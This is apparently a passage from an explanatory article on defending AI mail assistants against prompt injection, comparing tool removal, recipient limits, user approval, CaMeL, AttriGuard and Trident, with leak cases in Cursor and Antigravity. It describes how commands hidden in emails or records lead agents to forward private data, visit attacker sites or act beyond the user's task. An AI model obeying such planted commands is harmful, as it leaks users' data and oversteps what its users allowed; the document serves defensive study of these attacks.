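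Considus removes the tools instead of having the software refuse to run them, because an embedded command can't make a model use a tool it doesn't have. This stops the command from sending mail through the connector. Data can still leak by other routes, such as an image that the user's chat program loads, and the command can still cause a false summary. The office worker also has to send every reply herself.

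Drafts are a reasonable compromise, but she still has to read them, since a hidden command could have changed the text or added a recipient. The assistant may also reread a draft later. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) classes drafts and contacts as trusted because the mail program manages them, and messages and attachments as untrusted. That makes sense for drafts she wrote herself, but a draft the assistant wrote after reading a stranger's message may contain text from that message. The agent design in *Trident* (2026) deals with this by treating anything an earlier agent task wrote as untrusted.

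A designer can also choose the tools for each task before the assistant reads any mail. The assistant then gets tools for searching and reading when it has to write a summary, and a tool for sending only when it has to reply. In the simulated bank described earlier, this stopped most attacks on GPT-4o, but the model also completed far fewer legitimate tasks.

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) sorted the 144 combinations of user task and attack in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool or file that the user's task would never call for, so limiting the assistant to what the task needs could block it. In the other 47, about a third, the steps of the user's task could be enough for the attack, so the details of each action need to be checked instead.

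### Controlling who can receive mail

Considus' software records where each address first appeared. The assistant can write to addresses from message headers, such as the sender's, but not to an address that appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment. The model can't influence this rule. To allow another address, the user adds it to a settings file that the assistant can't change.

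This restriction stops the assistant from obeying a command to forward the budget to an address given in the message. It doesn't stop a reply to the stranger, because anyone who writes to the office worker becomes a permitted recipient. It also doesn't check whether a recipient should have the information, so the assistant could still send the supplier the thread about finding a cheaper supplier. The restriction makes introductions harder as well. If a colleague's message gives a new accountant's address, the office worker has to approve the address or write to the accountant herself.

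A company could use a stricter list. In an example from *Trident*, the assistant can send mail only within the company and to vendor contacts on file, and can pay those vendors up to $5,000. This would prevent the assistant from emailing the stranger, but also from emailing a new customer.

### Asking the user first

Considus' sending tools do not run until the assistant sets a marker, which it should do only after showing the user the recipient, subject and text. Considus calls this "a speed bump and not a wall", because a manipulated assistant could set the marker itself. Confirmation is stronger if separate software shows the message and records the user's answer. Trident's software does this and also labels untrusted content so the user can see which parts came from outside.

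The user still has to read what she approves. In attacks on *Trident*'s own set of test tasks, the software asked for approval about once per task. Only 5.7% to 8.8% of the requests, depending on the model, showed the attacker's action, and most of the others were for steps the task needed. Between 3.4% and 4.8% of attacks succeeded if the user approved everything, and none did if she rejected every request that showed the attacker's action. The researchers calculated both figures from recorded runs and did not test real users, whose results would presumably fall between the two.

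Malicious requests would be much rarer in ordinary use, where most tasks are not under attack. In the tests, a user saw the attacker's action in 6.7% of attacked tasks. At that rate, if an attacker targeted 1 task in 1,000 and each task produced one request, about 1 request in 15,000 would be malicious. An office worker who approved ten requests every working day would see a malicious one about every six years, and by then she would probably be approving requests without reading them.

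Showing users fewer approval requests should help. Trident's software automatically approves an action that needs review if all its inputs come from trusted sources and it complies with the administrator's rules. The user therefore sees only requests that involve some outside text.

### Blocking outside addresses

An assistant without a sending tool may still leak data through images and links. Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of his three conditions to remove. A program that displays mail summaries could load no external content, and the user would lose little.

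Vendors more often limit the assistant to a list of approved sites, but in the Superhuman and Cowork cases the data left through an approved address. Antigravity, a coding tool that Google released in November 2025, had a similar weakness. Its browser's default list of approved sites included one where anyone can record incoming requests.

Another approach is to control where the assistant gets web addresses. In September 2025, Anthropic introduced a tool that lets Claude open a page only if its address has already appeared in the conversation, so Claude can't add an account number to it. Willison considers this the most protective of the tool's default limits, but he notes that addresses in "user" messages are allowed, and developers often put outside text in those messages. Anthropic advises using the tool only in trusted environments or with data that isn't sensitive, and a mailbox meets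 neither condition. The rule also prevents Claude from opening a page by working out its address.

### Giving the assistant less mail to read

In May 2026 the NCSC advised organisations to give agents only the access they need, for the shortest time required, and never to give them unrestricted access to sensitive data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

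An assistant needs only the day's mail to summarise it. If the software let it open nothing else, the stranger's command could reach the invoice and the manager's note but not the salaries in last month's budget. Login codes would still be at risk because they arrive in new messages. But much of an assistant's usefulness comes from old mail. The office worker couldn't ask what the supplier charged last year unless she allowed a wider search. The software could widen the search for that one question, provided the permission came from her and not from the text of a message.

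### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, tracks individual pieces of data and checks whether each action is allowed to use them. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to use two language models. A privileged model chooses the actions but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools.

Data can still leak when the models are separated. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the example of an agent whose plan includes sending a reply. An embedded command can't add a step to the plan, but it can make the quarantined model copy private notes into the reply, which the agent then sends. CaMeL therefore labels the data as well as separating the models.

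Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe the process. Suppose the office worker tells her assistant to ask the supplier to confirm the total on today's invoice:

1. The privileged model receives her request and a description of the tools, but none of her mail. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that finds the invoice, extracts the total, looks up the supplier in her contacts and sends the question.
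2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. It stores the invoice without showing it to the privileged model.
3. The program gives the invoice to the quarantined model and asks for the total. An embedded command may make that model return the wrong number, but it can't make it use a tool or change the program.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with who may read it. The total came from an outside email and the address from her contacts.
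5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, the values and their labels, including the labels of any data used to produce those values. It then allows or denies the call.

A policy could allow the question to the supplier but block a message whose recipient came from the text of an email. It could also block a message containing the budget unless the recipient was allowed to read the budget. These checks apply no matter how persuasive the stranger's wording is.

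### What CaMeL prevents and what it costs

Other researchers reran CaMeL in 2026 on AgentDojo's tasks. The completion rates below are for tasks without an attack:

| Test by | Model | Completed without a defence | Completed with CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 57.6% | 38.0% | 0% |
| He and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | 59.8% | 37.0% | 0% |
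| *Trident* | GPT-4.1 | 82.5% | 42.3% | 0% |
| *Trident* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.6% | 46.4% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every attack in this test without a defence, so CaMeL could only make it less useful there. In He and colleagues' tests under attack, CaMeL also increased the average time per task on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 11 seconds to 165.

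Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL on the 16 banking tasks with and without its data policies. Adding the policies reduced the share of tasks completed from 66.7% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2, and from 70.8% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. Across both models, 5 of 622 attacks succeeded without the policies, and none of 588 succeeded with them. Fixing the plan in advance therefore stopped nearly all the attacks, and the policies stopped the rest but roughly halved the number of tasks CaMeL completed. These results may understate the policies' value because the attacks were written beforehand, and an attacker who knew that the policies were off would concentrate on changing the data.

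The same researchers found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. CaMeL updates a value's label when a program changes the value. But an unchanged value can also reveal a secret, if the program would have changed it had the secret been different. They built an alternative, Randori, in a programming language whose security properties they proved by computer. It lets the privileged model approve particular uses of untrusted data while writing the program, before seeing any of that data. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75% of the banking tasks, though completion rates have wide margins of error because there were only 16 tasks. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both in a task where the user had told the agent to make whatever payment a file specified.

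Other successors extend CaMeL itself. CaMeLoT, by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole program before running any of it. If it finds a forbidden sequence of steps, it sends the program back to the privileged model for repair. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the two-model pattern to agents that work through a browser. Plans for these agents have to allow for screens that the privileged model will never see.

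*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail when one agent passes work to another. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague. One agent fetches the records, and another sends the summary. Each agent uses CaMeL, but the sending agent receives the summary as part of its instructions. A command planted in the records therefore reaches its privileged model as if the user had written it, and the agent also emails the applicants' details to an outside address. The paper's fix is to pass instructions and data between agents separately. In wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix.

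### Checking what caused an action

AttriGuard, the defence by He and colleagues described earlier, lets the model read everything. It then repeats each step with the outside text weakened and blocks any tool call that doesn't reappear. To weaken the text, an auxiliary model rewrites structured data as plain sentences and commands as reports of what was requested. The agent's earlier actions stay the same in the repeat.

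If the repeated step uses the same tool with different details, a model decides whether the call still fits the user's request. Calls that go ahead use the details from the original text, because rewriting might lose something the task needs, such as an account number.

On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the agent completed 67.4% of tasks with AttriGuard, 57.6% without a defence and 38.0% with CaMeL. On Llama 3.3 70B, it completed 54.4% with AttriGuard, 59.8% without a defence and 37.0% with CaMeL. Tasks on Gemini took 32 seconds each with AttriGuard, about three times as long as without a defence but much less than with CaMeL. He and colleagues removed 62 of the 944 attack tests as outside the defence's aims, and AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in the remaining tests.

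The adapted attacks mentioned earlier came from an automated attacker that had full knowledge of AttriGuard and could make 200 attempts at each of 61 tests. It beat AttriGuard in 4 tests on Gemini and 6 on Llama. Three other defences on Gemini failed in 30% to 82% of the same tests. Raising the limit to 500 attempts on Gemini led to no further successes against AttriGuard.

All the successful attacks tried to make the agent visit a website that seemed to offer more information. The visit looked like a sensible part of the task, so the second run did not block it. Few attacks succeeded, but they matter for a mail assistant because loading a web address can leak data. The address in the test was fixed and carried nothing private, but AttriGuard would be safer combined with limits on outside addresses. Unlike CaMeL, AttriGuard also depends on models that read the attacker's text, and He and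 colleagues do not claim that it is provably secure.

### From a summary to "do what my manager's email asks"

A plain summary is easy to protect with CaMeL. The program fetches the day's mail, gives it to the quarantined model and shows the office worker the result. The program has no step that sends anything, and the stranger's command can't add one. If her screen also loads nothing from outside, the budget stays in her mailbox. The command could still falsify the summary.

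The assistant can also send the budget to finance if she names the file and the recipient herself, because the privileged model can then include both in the program before anything reads her mail.

A request like "Do what my manager's email asks" is much harder to handle, because the privileged model can't plan the steps without knowing what the email says. When Garby and colleagues told CaMeL to follow the instructions in a file, the privileged model wrote a program with an option for every tool, and the file's text determined which tools ran. With the data policies off, an attacker who could change the text could therefore choose the tools.

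*Trident* offers a partial solution that uses three models. The first writes rules for the task, based on the user's request, before the other two start. The second plans the task, and the third reads untrusted text. The planner can ask the reader only questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a manager's email asks for a file to be sent, and to which of seven departments. The planner never reads the email itself, but can pass its text to a tool if the rules allow it.

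The software measures how much these answers could influence the plan. A question with *n* possible answers counts as log₂ *n* bits, so the yes-or-no question counts as 1 bit and the choice of seven departments or none counts as 3. Signals such as whether an action failed also count. If an administrator limits a task to *b* bits, outside text can lead the agent into at most 2^*b* different sequences of visible actions, with everything else held fixed. A limit of 4 bits would allow at most 16 sequences. The researchers proved this by computer.

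In practice the limit is much weaker than that example suggests. A single bit can do harm if it decides whether the budget is sent. The median task in the tests also used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for other signals, depending on the model. Even 24 bits would allow about 17 million sequences. The researchers set the limits too high to matter in their main tests, and they credit the results to the rules, the user's approval and keeping text from the planner.

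The test of Trident used 45 tasks, and in nearly all of them part of the plan depended on outside text. With GPT-4.1, Trident completed 54.2% of the tasks under attack, and CaMeL completed 9.8%. But in 18 tasks where the text determined which actions to take, Trident completed only 22.0% to 41.4%, depending on the model. In a sample of 48 failures, only one happened because the planner needed text it couldn't read. In 27, the planner chose the wrong record, value or tool, though some of these mistakes may also have come from not seeing the text.

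In three tasks, the user told the agent only where to find its instructions, much like "do what my manager's email asks". If the user approved every request, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks on these tasks succeeded. The researchers argue that no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from the attacker's in such tasks, because the attacker's instruction looks like the ones the user told the agent to follow.

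The office worker can make the job easier by giving a more specific instruction, such as "Send the budget my manager asks for in this morning's email, but only to someone in finance." The assistant still has to find out which budget to send and to which colleague, but the software can block any recipient outside finance. This protects her from the stranger, but not from someone who has taken over her manager's account and wants finance to receive the wrong file.

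The Trident researchers avoided the newest models because those already resist the standard attacks, so their results show what such a design adds to weaker models. It may add less to a stronger model, but the extra cost would remain. Tasks run with Trident cost $0.10 to $0.24 each, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 without a defence.

### Who has to limit the damage

Some restrictions have to come from the vendor, such as Microsoft's repairs to the Copilot outlets. Other vendors leave more to their users. In 2025 Zenity Labs showed that a support ticket could make Cursor, a coding tool, leak a developer's login token. Cursor replied that this was "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to sources of trusted content. Willison thinks this is difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model. It would be impossible for a mail assistant, since anyone can write to the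 user.

Google's handling of Antigravity led to a similar dispute. PromptArmor's *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* describes how a command in an online guide made the tool steal login details and code. Johann Rehberger's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, on Embrace The Red, describes five weaknesses, two of which let data leak. He had reported those two in May 2025 to the makers of Windsurf, whose code Google later licensed for Antigravity.

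After researchers began reporting these problems, Google published a list of known issues and said its team was working on fixes. The list included data leaks through prompt injection. Willison (2025) notes that this made reports of such leaks ineligible for a bug reward. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* exclude issues the company already knows about.

That exclusion is reasonable, because a reward programme pays for new information. It doesn't mean that Google considers the leaks acceptable or never pays for injection flaws. According to CyberScoop, Pillar Security reported a different Antigravity flaw on 6 January 2026, and Google fixed it on 28 February and paid a reward. But users remain at risk from a leak listed as known until Google fixes it.

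Google's Antigravity shows users a notice that its agent may take unsafe actions that lose or leak data. Mindgard, a security company, objects that users must accept the notice to use any of the product's main features, so it isn't a meaningful barrier. Accepting it also gives users no new way to limit what the agent can send.

David C expects organisations to manage the risk that remains, but an employer that buys a mail assistant can remove tools, restrict recipients or narrow access to old mail only if the vendor provides those settings. The employer also has to know how the product can send data out, and the Copilot sandbox flaw showed that a vendor's documentation can be wrong about this.
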